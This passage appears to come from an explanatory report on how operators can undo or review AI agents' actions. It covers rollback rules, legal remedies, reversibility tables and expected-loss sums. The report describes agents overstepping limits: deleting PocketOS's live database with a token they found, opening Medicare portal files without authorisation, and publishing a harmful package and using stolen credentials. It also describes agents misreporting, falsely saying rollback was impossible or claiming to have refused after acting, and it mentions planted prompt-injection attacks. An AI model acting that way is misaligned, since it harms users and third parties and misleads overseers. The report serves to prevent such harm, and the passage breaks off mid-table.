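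When a long job goes wrong, Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest step with a lasting effect that conflicts with what the user wants. In 1,008 simulated runs, this gave results about as good as starting again from scratch and threw away 14.6 times fewer finished steps. But the rule also undoes any good work the agent did after that point, and it takes no account of what other people did in the meantime. It is a sensible default when the agent works alone, but in a shared database it is usually better to reverse only the wrong changes.

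Finally, the chain should check that the 200 bookings are back and the 30 later ones are still there, and list the rooms that are now double-booked.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

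PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the disk space that holds a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete anything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database.

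A single call to Railway's API deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's live data and its backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old.

The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. His newest customers were still paying through Stripe, a payments company, but the old copy had no accounts for them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

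It seems safe to conclude that PocketOS got its data back, though no outsider has checked that every booking was restored. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the company couldn't fully recover data from the past few months. That was true when Crane wrote his first post, but he soon announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer is running again "with all their data". Crane's confirmation is good evidence because he had harshly criticized Railway the day before and had contacted lawyers.

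Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes from the time they got in touch. Railway keeps disaster backups of its customers' data at another site, even for customers who have set up none of their own. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. PocketOS's customers therefore spent about two days rebuilding by hand what Railway could restore. The recovery depended on knowing which copies existed and on a person at Railway with the authority to use them.

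During those two days, the rental firms had been adding new and rebuilt bookings to the three-month-old copy. When the full data returned, somebody had to combine the two sets without losing the weekend's rentals or entering Saturday's customers twice. Neither company describes how they did it, but the merge probably took much longer than 30 minutes.

Another Railway customer was less lucky. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS's. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. The 6.8 million views of Crane's post may well have helped him, though the thread doesn't show whether anyone looked for a disaster backup in the earlier case.

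In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asked for the same treatment as PocketOS after accidentally deleting a group of tables inside a database. Someone replied that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which is part of the equipment Railway runs, and Railway keeps snapshots in case customers want to reverse such a loss. A command that a customer runs inside their own database looks like normal use to the host. Anyone who lets an agent run database commands therefore needs their own backups, even if the host keeps copies of everything.

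Railway has since changed the API so that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), and it now delays deleting the backups too. These changes would have spared PocketOS nearly all its trouble, since Crane knew about the deletion within minutes. The 48-hour window wouldn't help a firm whose agent deletes something at six on a Friday evening if nobody looks until Monday, because it closes at six on Sunday. A three- or four-day window would cover most weekends, and storage for one extra day is cheap.

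### When the agent says that nothing can be done

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it generated a long confession, listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed. He treats this as testimony. The confession may well describe what went wrong, but a language model can generate a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true, so the record of the calls the agent made is better evidence.

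An agent's claims about recovery deserve even more suspicion, because people act on them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. By his account on X, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that Replit's rollback feature couldn't bring the database back. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked.

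An agent may know little about the platform it runs on and may not say so. If Lemkin had believed his agent, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand, as PocketOS's customers did, or let the reversal window pass. Whatever the agent says, the operator should check the platform's documentation and then ask its staff whether the data can be restored. The documentation can also be wrong, as it was when it led Crane to think that his backups were gone for good.

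### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared from the production company's server. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. Aftonbladet said several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

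It isn't clear that an AI agent deleted the edited season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge*. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a Russian-language report, says the broadcaster, TV4, first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had been acting on its own. TV4 later said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

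Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 would benefit from an ordinary explanation. Both versions could be true if a person gave an agent the wrong instruction or too much access. Little has been published, so the case is poor evidence about the reliability of AI agents.

The Mastiff case is better evidence about backups, because nobody disputes what happened to them. The backup system had failed, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also reports, but the raw footage survived. Editors can therefore compensate for the deletion by cutting the season again, though this is very expensive and may produce a slightly different show.

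Editing programs usually store an edit as a small project file that lists which pieces of footage to show and when. If Mastiff's editors worked that way, a daily copy of those files on a separate disk would have taken up almost no space compared with the footage and saved most of the work. A firm should first back up the files that would take people longest to remake, rather than the largest ones. It should also try restoring a few files every month or so, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing until they need it.

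### Effects outside the restored system

Even a perfectly restored database can conflict with what has happened outside it. If the agent that deleted the hotel chain's 200 bookings had used the proper cancellation tool, and the tool had refunded each guest, restoring the bookings would leave 200 guests with both a room and their money back. The chain could charge them again, but some cards would have expired and some guests would object because they had already booked elsewhere.

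Few systems help with this. Ding and colleagues found that rollback was the rarest capability in research on agents with lasting memory. They were studying mainly what agents store, which is the easier half of the problem, so tools that also reverse an agent's effects on other companies' systems are presumably even rarer. Ding and colleagues argue that every outside commitment, such as a half-finished purchase, should at least be traceable to the stored information that led the agent to make it. With such a link, the hotel chain could list the 200 refunds instead of searching its payment records for refunds issued around noon and working out which were mistakes.

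The agent's own memory needs attention too. If the operator resets the agent to a point before the mistake, it has no record of sending the refunds and may send them again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects separately and uses that record to limit what the agent can repeat after a reset. If the operator leaves the memory alone, the agent may reuse its method for finding duplicates, which it may have stored as a lesson from a successful job because nothing failed at the time. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can replay a stored skill in a situation that it no longer fits. The operator should find whatever the agent stored during the faulty job and correct or delete it before giving the agent access to the bookings again.

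## Disclosures, physical acts and deaths

The hotel chain could restore its deleted bookings because a restored database row is as good as the original. Nobody can do the same for a secret that a stranger has read, a hole drilled in the wrong place, or a person who has died. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate disclosures to outsiders as irreversible (R4). They let an operator lower the class of many other tools by documenting how to undo their effects, but not the class of a disclosure. People can still do something after most of these harms, though how much varies widely.

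### What a stranger can still use

If a clinic's AI agent emails a patient's file to the wrong person, the clinic can cut off further access, for example by deleting the file from a shared folder, but it can't remove what the recipient has already learned. It can, however, make some kinds of information useless to the recipient.

| What the stranger learned | What makes it useless | What remains |
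|---|---|---|
| The patient's password | A new password | Anything the stranger copied before the change |
| Her card number | A new card | Payments already made, which she can dispute |
| Her home address | Moving house | The cost of moving |
| Her diagnosis | Nothing | The stranger knows it |

Large data breaches differ in the same way. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several in Australia. In 2022 the phone company Optus lost the addresses, driving licence numbers and passport numbers of 9.5 million customers. Governments could issue new licences and passports, which was expensive but worked. Two months later the health insurer Medibank reported that someone had taken personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people, whose medical histories could not be replaced. Medibank refused to pay a ransom, and the criminals published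 some of the records. Paying might not have helped, because the criminals could have promised to delete the data and kept a copy.

It also matters whether anyone read the file. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital that sends out a record by mistake must consider whether the recipient viewed it. The regulators give the example of a nurse who hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back at once. If she can reasonably conclude that the patient had no time to read them, the hospital doesn't have to treat the mistake as a breach. The clinic should therefore first check whether the stranger has opened the email. If she hasn't, deleting it quickly comes close to undoing the disclosure.

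If the recipient has read the message, the clinic can ask her to delete it and confirm in writing that she has. The clinic should also tell the patient, who may want to talk to her family before they hear the news from somebody else. Laws can also limit what people do with the information. Since 2014, US health insurers have not been able to turn customers away because of an illness, so a leaked diagnosis does less harm there than it once did, though that rule doesn't stop a neighbour from gossiping about it.

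### Privileged documents

US courts have come closest to reversing a disclosure. In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, except for privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its own lawyers. A large case can involve hundreds of thousands of documents, so a few privileged ones are handed over by mistake.

Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a side that discloses privileged documents by mistake notifies the other side and explains why they are privileged. The recipient must then promptly return, destroy or lock away every copy. It must try to retrieve any copies it has passed on, and it may not use the contents until the judge rules on the claim. Under a separate rule of evidence, the documents stay privileged if the sender took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterwards. The two sides can also ask the judge at the start for an order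 that no disclosure in the case will end anyone's privilege, so that they don't have to argue about who was careful.

The sender still has to act in time. In 2022, lawyers for the broadcaster Alex Jones accidentally sent the other side a copy of his phone's contents. Under Texas rules, they had ten days after learning of the mistake to identify the privileged material and claim it back. They asked the opposing lawyer to disregard the files but never identified what was privileged, and he used the text messages to question Jones in court.

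Even when a claim is made in time, the opposing lawyers still know what they read. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors*, a lawyer got hold of his opponents' confidential notes, studied them, and used them to question their expert witnesses. The trial court couldn't make him forget the notes, so it removed him, his colleagues and the experts on his side from the case. California's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2007.

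These remedies work because the court knows who has the documents and can punish them. The judge also controls the case, which is where a privileged letter is mainly useful. If a law firm's AI agent sent the same letter to a newspaper, the rules would not help, because the newspaper isn't a party. According to the official note on the evidence rule, a firm that uses software to screen documents can still meet the requirement of reasonable care, depending on the circumstances. Getting the judge's order before the agent starts work would be safer.

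### Two disclosures by AI agents in 2026

On the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the magazine, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything.

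| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | |
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal | 4 |

The 54 days OpenAI took to find the incident are easier to excuse than the 29 it then took to tell the agency. Finding it required a review of billions of runs, but reporting it took only an email, which OpenAI sent to an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia had noticed the intrusion in the meantime.

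The agency then strengthened the portal, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time and told the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The 88-day delay probably did little damage because the files held no personal data, but if they had held passwords, a thief would have had that time to use them.

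OpenAI's logs were valuable because they made it possible to identify the affected files. If the logs are complete, the government does not need to warn any patients. It still had reason to check, and began its own forensic investigation.

Logs also complicate the clean-up, because a log that shows what an agent read may contain another copy of the disclosed text. If OpenAI deleted the log, investigators would lose their best evidence. A sensible answer, taken from the rule on privileged documents, is to lock the copy away until the dispute is over.

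Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model took that company's credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys, and used them to reach more of its systems.

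PyPI's security systems removed the package, which prevented new downloads but did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. The owners of those systems need to replace every credential that the package could have read. New credentials stop further access to the security company's systems, but they don't undo the disclosure of data the model had already read. Anthropic notified that company, two organisations affected by other tests, and PyPI. Anthropic does not mention telling the owners of the other 14 systems, who may be hard to trace.

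Anthropic started its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two that replied had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dates from April, so at least one intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic considers the most serious incident to be one in which another model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

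The organisations had one advantage over Medibank's customers. The data went to an identifiable company that has good reasons to cooperate and that a court could order to delete it. In this respect, a disclosure to an AI developer is more like a privileged letter sent to the opposing lawyers than a theft by an anonymous criminal. But the victim first has to find out about the disclosure. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification. The government plans to introduce one in 2027.

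### Actions that leave the computer

Database designers also had to deal with physical acts. In *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray sorted the actions in a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as changing a database record, if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, are permanent once done. In a later interview, Dr. Dobb's' *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, he added the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

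Whether an action is real in Gray's sense does not depend on its size. Handing a customer a $20 note is a real action, while moving $20 million between two accounts in one bank's database is a protected one.

Gray's solution was to delay real actions until everything else had succeeded. Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for $200. If the machine paid first and the bank's computer then failed to record the withdrawal, the customer would have the cash and an unchanged balance. So the system checks the balance, reduces it by $200, and adds the payment to a list of deferred actions. It pays out only when the transaction commits. Each deferred action has a number, so if the computer crashes and goes through the list again, it can skip the payments it has already made.

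The machine can still jam after the bank has reduced the balance. The bank then has to credit the $200 back, which is much easier than recovering cash from a customer who has left.

Deferring an action protects against failures during the transaction, but not against a wrong instruction. If an agent orders a hole 5 millimetres too far to the left and every step succeeds, the drill makes the hole in the wrong place. Gray says in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006) that once something has left the system, compensation has to come from "outside the computer's world".

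### Damage that money can repair

If the drill ruined a standard steel bracket, the factory can buy another for perhaps $30, and the new one is as good as the old. If it went through a beam that holds up a floor, a welder can repair the beam, but an engineer has to inspect it and may reduce the load it can carry. If it went through an old painting, a restorer can fill the hole so well that visitors don't notice, but that part of the painting is now the restorer's work. The drill does the same thing each time, but how much harm remains after the replacement or repair depends on what it went through.

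A small, reversible act can therefore do permanent damage. In September 2020, a cleaner at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State heard an alarm on a laboratory freezer and switched off a circuit breaker, apparently while trying to help. Switching a breaker back on takes a second, but by the time staff discovered the problem the next day, the freezer had warmed from −80°C to −32°C. The university later sued the cleaner's employer for more than $1 million, saying that the cleaner had ruined over 20 years of research.

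AI agents will face more situations like this one. Anthropic is already previewing a specification that lets them operate equipment in laboratories and factories. If an agent can operate a power switch, the operator's decision to label that action reversible should depend on what the switch keeps cold and how long that lasts without power, not on whether the switch can be turned back on.

Some damage can be repaired only with time. If someone wrongly fells an old oak, the landowner can plant a new one that day for a few dollars, but it will take 200 years to match the old one.

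### The Tempe crash

Gray joked that the Greek hero Theseus invented the log when he unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. Following the string reversed his journey, but it did not bring back the Minotaur he had killed.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The car recorded its sensor data, its software's decisions and video of Vasquez, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second.

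| Time | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The sensors first detected Herzberg. The car was going about 44 miles per hour |
| The next 4.4 seconds | The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and dropped her earlier movements each time, so it couldn't predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software identified a likely collision, but Uber had designed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms |
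| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |
| Impact | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

Vasquez had been looking down at a television programme on her phone for most of the last few seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, Uber's failure to guard against drivers losing concentration in a car that mostly drives itself, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk.

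The records helped investigators find out what could have saved Herzberg. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking on, and the car avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 miles per hour. Uber stopped testing after the crash. Before it returned to public roads, it removed the one-second wait, left Volvo's braking on, and put two employees in each car.

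The records also mattered to the legal cases. In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years after the crash, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. People still disagree about whether the outcome was fair to her, since Uber had designed the system and put her alone in the car. Even when records show who did what, a court or the public has to decide how much responsibility each person bears.

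Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. In Arizona, damages for a death go to the spouse, children and parents, and to the dead person's estate only if none of them survive. Historically, no one could recover damages for a death. In an English case of 1808, a man whose wife died about a month after a stagecoach accident could recover only for that month, because the court held that a person's death was not an injury anyone could sue for. Parliament gave relatives a claim in 1846, and American states followed.

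The law now compensates people for losing someone, but the person who died gets nothing. One odd result is that a death can cost the wrongdoer less than a severe injury, because an injured survivor may need decades of care. More detailed records would not have changed this, and the Tempe records were already about as complete as an investigator could want.

### When a court can act beforehand

Courts normally wait until someone has suffered harm and then order a payment, but they make an exception when payment would come too late to help. A person who asks a US federal court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the trial, has to show that she is likely to win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter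 v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the navy's use of sonar near whales, and held that a possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough.

A harm is irreparable if a court couldn't adequately make up for it later, whatever its size. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to treat a dismissed employee's lost income as irreparable, since she could recover back pay later. Knight Capital's $460 million loss normally wouldn't count as irreparable either, because a court can add up a trading loss and order someone to pay it. Courts sometimes make an exception for a loss that would destroy a business before the trial. The threatened release of a trade secret or a medical file usually does count as irreparable.

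Suppose a builder is about to fell a 200-year-old oak, and a neighbour claims that it stands on her land. The trial is a year away, and waiting would cost the builder $60,000. In a 1986 case, the federal judge Richard Posner wrote the choice as a formula. The court should grant the order if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the chance that the neighbour wins at trial, H₁ is the harm to her if the court wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the harm to the builder if it wrongly grants it. If P is 0.6 and the oak is worth $100,000 to her, the left side is $60,000 and the right side is $24,000, so the court should stop the builder.

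Valuing the oak is the weak point, since the neighbour is in court because no sum would replace it. But the court can avoid much of the difficulty by making her post a bond, which pays the builder if she loses. A $60,000 bond would cover his losses from the delay, so a wrong order would cost him little. The court can then risk a wrongful delay, which money can correct, to avoid the wrongful loss of the oak.

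An injunction requires somebody who knows what is about to happen and has time to reach a judge. A court can issue an emergency order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side, but Uber's software had 1.2 seconds. For most actions by AI agents, the operator has to provide this check itself by requiring approval before irreversible acts.

### Whether everything has a price

One could object that nothing in this section is irreversible, because enough money can make up for almost any harm. People trade their privacy for shop discounts, take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and accept settlements for the death of a relative. Governments use a standard figure for the value of a life, and in 2023 the US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million per life to decide which safety measures were worth their cost.

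That figure applies to small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. It doesn't follow that any of them would accept $13.2 million to die for certain. The philosopher John Broome made this argument in 1978, pointing out that a project seems affordable only while nobody knows whom it will kill, and that no finite sum would satisfy that person if they knew. One reply is that nobody could drive or build anything if a certain death had to count as an infinite cost. That seems to justify accepting small risks for good reasons, but it doesn't make the payment after a death compensation for the person who died.

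The objection is more convincing for disclosures and physical damage. Some patients would have sold their diagnosis to a drug company for $500, and a new bracket serves a factory as well as the old one. But compensation requires a payer with enough money. If Medibank had owed each of its 9.7 million affected customers $1,000, it would have owed $9.7 billion. MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed the health information of about 12.9 million people in a 2024 breach and went into administration, so it had little to offer them.

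Someone also has to decide whether the payment is enough. Waghmare and Sufi leave this to the party the agent acts for, which works when that party bears the loss. But when an agent discloses a stranger's medical file, the operator can't accept the remaining harm on her behalf. She could have refused to sell her diagnosis for $500, but once it has leaked, she can only take the money or sue for more. An operator who believes money would cover a harm to other people can test this by asking some of them beforehand what they would accept.

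## Deciding in advance which agent actions may wait for later review

The firm that runs an AI agent has to decide beforehand which actions need a check first and which ones someone can review in the log afterwards. Later review is reasonably safe if somebody would notice a mistake in time to reverse it, and if little harm would remain after the reversal.

### Sorting the actions

The operator should start by listing everything the agent can do, which is often more than the operator intends. The list should include anything the agent could do with a password or token it can reach, such as the one PocketOS's agent found.

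Commands that undo things belong on the list too, because an agent can use them to undo correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on 14 AI models by falsely blaming their finished, correct work for a later fault. The worst model damaged the work in 60% of its runs. In one example, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent works out that deleting the setting would take the secure site offline, and deletes it anyway. Software that watched for such cases cut the damage by 74%, but it relied on signals from the test itself, so an operator would have to build its own.

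Next, the operator writes down how someone would reverse each action, how long that stays possible, who would have to agree, and what harm would remain. On a busy weekend, a hotel might have only an hour to reopen a booking that its agent wrongly cancelled.

The operator also has to estimate how long it would take to notice a mistake. Past mistakes are the best guide. OpenAI, for example, took up to 54 days to find that its agent had opened files on Australia's Medicare portal. A firm with no past mistakes can plant a few harmless ones, such as a cancelled booking for an invented guest, and time how long its staff take to notice.

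Later review shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found that some carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Anyone who read only the final message would have thought nothing had happened.

If the reversal window is comfortably longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake and act on it, the operator can allow the action and review it later. If the window is too short, the operator can stage the action, which means the agent prepares it and continues the rest of the job while the system holds back the outside effects until someone has checked them. For the most harmful actions, the agent should stop and wait for a person's approval.

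The operator may also want to forbid some actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action against a list of forbidden ones, then against a list of allowed ones, and sending anything on neither list to a person. That way, an action nobody anticipated doesn't go ahead automatically.

The table sorts ten actions for an invented firm whose staff read the agent's log at 9 a.m. every working day. If the agent makes a mistake at 6 p.m. on a Friday, nobody will see it for 63 hours. The windows marked "say" are also invented.

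| Action | How to reverse it | Window | Who decides | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file, with the old version saved | Restore or merge the old version | As long as the firm keeps it, say 30 days | The firm | Work that people based on the edit | Allow |
| Cancel a customer's booking | Reopen it | Until someone else takes the room | The firm | The customer may have booked elsewhere | Stage |
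| Delete records, with a tested backup | Copy the missing records back | Until the last good copy expires, say 6 days | The firm | Conflicts with newer records | Allow a few, require approval for many |
| Delete records, with no backup | None | None | Nobody | The cost of remaking them, if that is possible | Save a copy first, or require approval |
| Buy something by credit card | Cancel or return it, or dispute the charge if it never arrives | The return period, say 14 days, or 60 days or more for a dispute | The shop, then the card issuer | Return postage | Allow, with a spending limit |
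| Wire money to a new recipient | Ask for a recall | Often only hours | The recipient's bank | Possibly the whole sum | Require approval |
| Place an order for shares | Ask for a review if the price was far off | 30 minutes | The exchange | Losses at ordinary prices | Allow, with an automatic limit on the total position |
| Email a customer | Send a correction | None | Nobody can recall it | Whatever the customer has read | Stage, or require approval for personal data |
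| Share a folder with an outsider | Withdraw access | Until the outsider opens it | The firm | Whatever the outsider has read or copied | Require approval |
| Open a valve | Close it | Until the contents reach something they can harm | Whoever can reach the valve | Whatever the contents have damaged | Require approval |

In the row for shares, the deadline for challenging a trade is 30 minutes, so a review the next morning comes too late and the firm has to rely on the automatic limit. For card purchases, the firm could review its agent's orders once a week and still have time to return most of them.

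It is often better to make an action easier to undo than to require approval for it. Paying a new supplier by credit card instead of by wire moves the payment from the wire row to the card row, and saving a copy before each deletion moves the deletion up a row. Opening a valve needs no approval if it runs a garden sprinkler, but it does if it holds back a tank of acid.

Published lists classify email differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending an email as a recoverable action, which the agent may take as long as it notifies the user. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and universities, lists sent communications as irreversible. The table uses the stricter classification because its emails go to customers.

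Partnership on AI also counts all financial transactions as irreversible, which is too broad because chargebacks can reverse some of them. But it usefully considers how serious a failure would be as well as whether someone could reverse it. A hospital can correct a wrong dose in a patient's record within seconds, but an agent's dose changes should not wait until morning for review, because the patient could receive the wrong dose before then.

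Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default rule for each of their reversibility classes. An agent may take restorable actions and notify someone afterwards. It must ask before taking compensable ones, unless the operator has approved a budget in advance. It must ask every time before taking actions that are hard to recover from, and it may never take irreversible ones alone. This is a good starting point, but it doesn't account for how quickly someone would notice a mistake. If copies of a file expire after six days and nobody looks at the file for a month, the agent should not treat an edit to it as restorable.

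### What a mistake costs on average

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices of about $5,000 each, and one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong supplier. There is a 90% chance that somebody notices in time. The firm then gets back 95% of the money, and the work of recovering it costs $50. All these numbers are invented. The expected loss from one error is

d × [(1 − r) × L + c] + (1 − d) × L

where d is the chance of noticing in time, r is the share the firm then recovers, L is the loss, and c is the cost of the reversal. With these numbers, that is

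0.9 × ($250 + $50) + 0.1 × $5,000 = $770

Only one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, so the expected loss is $0.77 per payment. If nothing were recoverable, it would be $5.

Suppose a clerk could check each payment beforehand for $2, about four minutes of work, and would catch every error. For payments the firm can usually recover, the check would save only $0.77, so later review is cheaper. For payments it could never recover, the check would save $5, more than its $2 cost.

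Here is how the answer changes with the chance of noticing in time.

| Chance of noticing in time | Expected loss per payment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.30 | Review later |
| 90% | $0.77 | Review later |
| 64% | $1.99 | About equal |
| 50% | $2.65 | Check first |
| 0% | $5.00 | Check first |

A right to get the money back is therefore worth little if nobody checks for errors in time. Almost two-thirds of the $770 comes from the one error in ten that people notice too late. Noticing every error in time would cut the firm's loss per error to $300, while recovering all the money from the errors it already notices in time would cut it only to $545.

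The error rate is harder to know than the other numbers. With these figures, the check pays for itself if more than about one payment in 385 goes wrong, or one in 2,500 when nothing is recoverable. An agent that has made 1,000 payments without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the expected loss is $2.31 per payment and the check is worth having. The firm would need about 1,200 consecutive error-free payments before it could drop the check with the same confidence, or about 7,500 for payments it couldn't recover. So it makes sense to check everything at first and relax the checks later, even if the agent seems reliable.

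The $5,000 may also be too low. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step early in a job limits what anyone can correct later, so the harm from that step includes its later consequences. If an agent signs a non-refundable contract for a conference hall on the wrong weekend, then books the caterer and the speakers' flights to match, the loss is far more than the price of the hall.

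### Where the sum fails

Comparing the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a check can give an absurd answer when the mistake could kill someone. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million per life, a 1 in 100 million chance of a death has an expected cost of $0.13, so a $2 check would not be worth the money to a factory. But the factory would keep the $2 while its workers bore the risk, and nobody can estimate a chance that small for a new agent. If a valve could release poisonous gas into a room, the factory should fit a lock that keeps the valve shut while anyone is inside, whatever the expected cost of a mistake.

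The sum also assumes that errors are spread out. Suppose the paying agent makes 1,000 wrong payments in a year, each payment can be reversed only within ten working days, and the firm's staff can reverse 50 a day. If the errors come at four a day, the staff can keep up, and the year's loss is about $770,000. If a misread instruction causes all 1,000 in one afternoon, the staff can reverse only 500 in time, even if they notice at once, and the loss is $2.65 million.

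Software tends to repeat its mistakes, because the same instruction produces the same error every time, as Knight Capital found with its 4 million trades. Outsiders may not help more when the mistake is bigger. For example, US stock exchanges cancel fewer trades when an event affects many stocks. The operator should therefore cap the number and total value of payments the agent can make in a day. When the agent reaches either cap, it should stop until someone has reviewed the payments.

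A third problem is that the harm an agent does may not be accidental. If an attacker has tricked it, or it is pursuing a goal the operator didn't give it, it can pick whichever action does lasting damage. The average loss from its past actions is then a poor guide to the risk. The operator should instead consider the worst thing the agent could do with the actions that don't need approval, including by taking several of them in a row.

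Marking an action as reversible can also change how the agent behaves. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on requests that might match more than one record, comparing irreversible commands with reversible ones. In one version of the test, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the command was reversible. In another version, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs. An operator who measured the error rate under strict rules should therefore measure it again after relaxing them.

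### How approval rules did in tests

Waghmare and Sufi counted where different rules would have paused the agent for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that carried it out.

| Rule | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
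|---|---|---|
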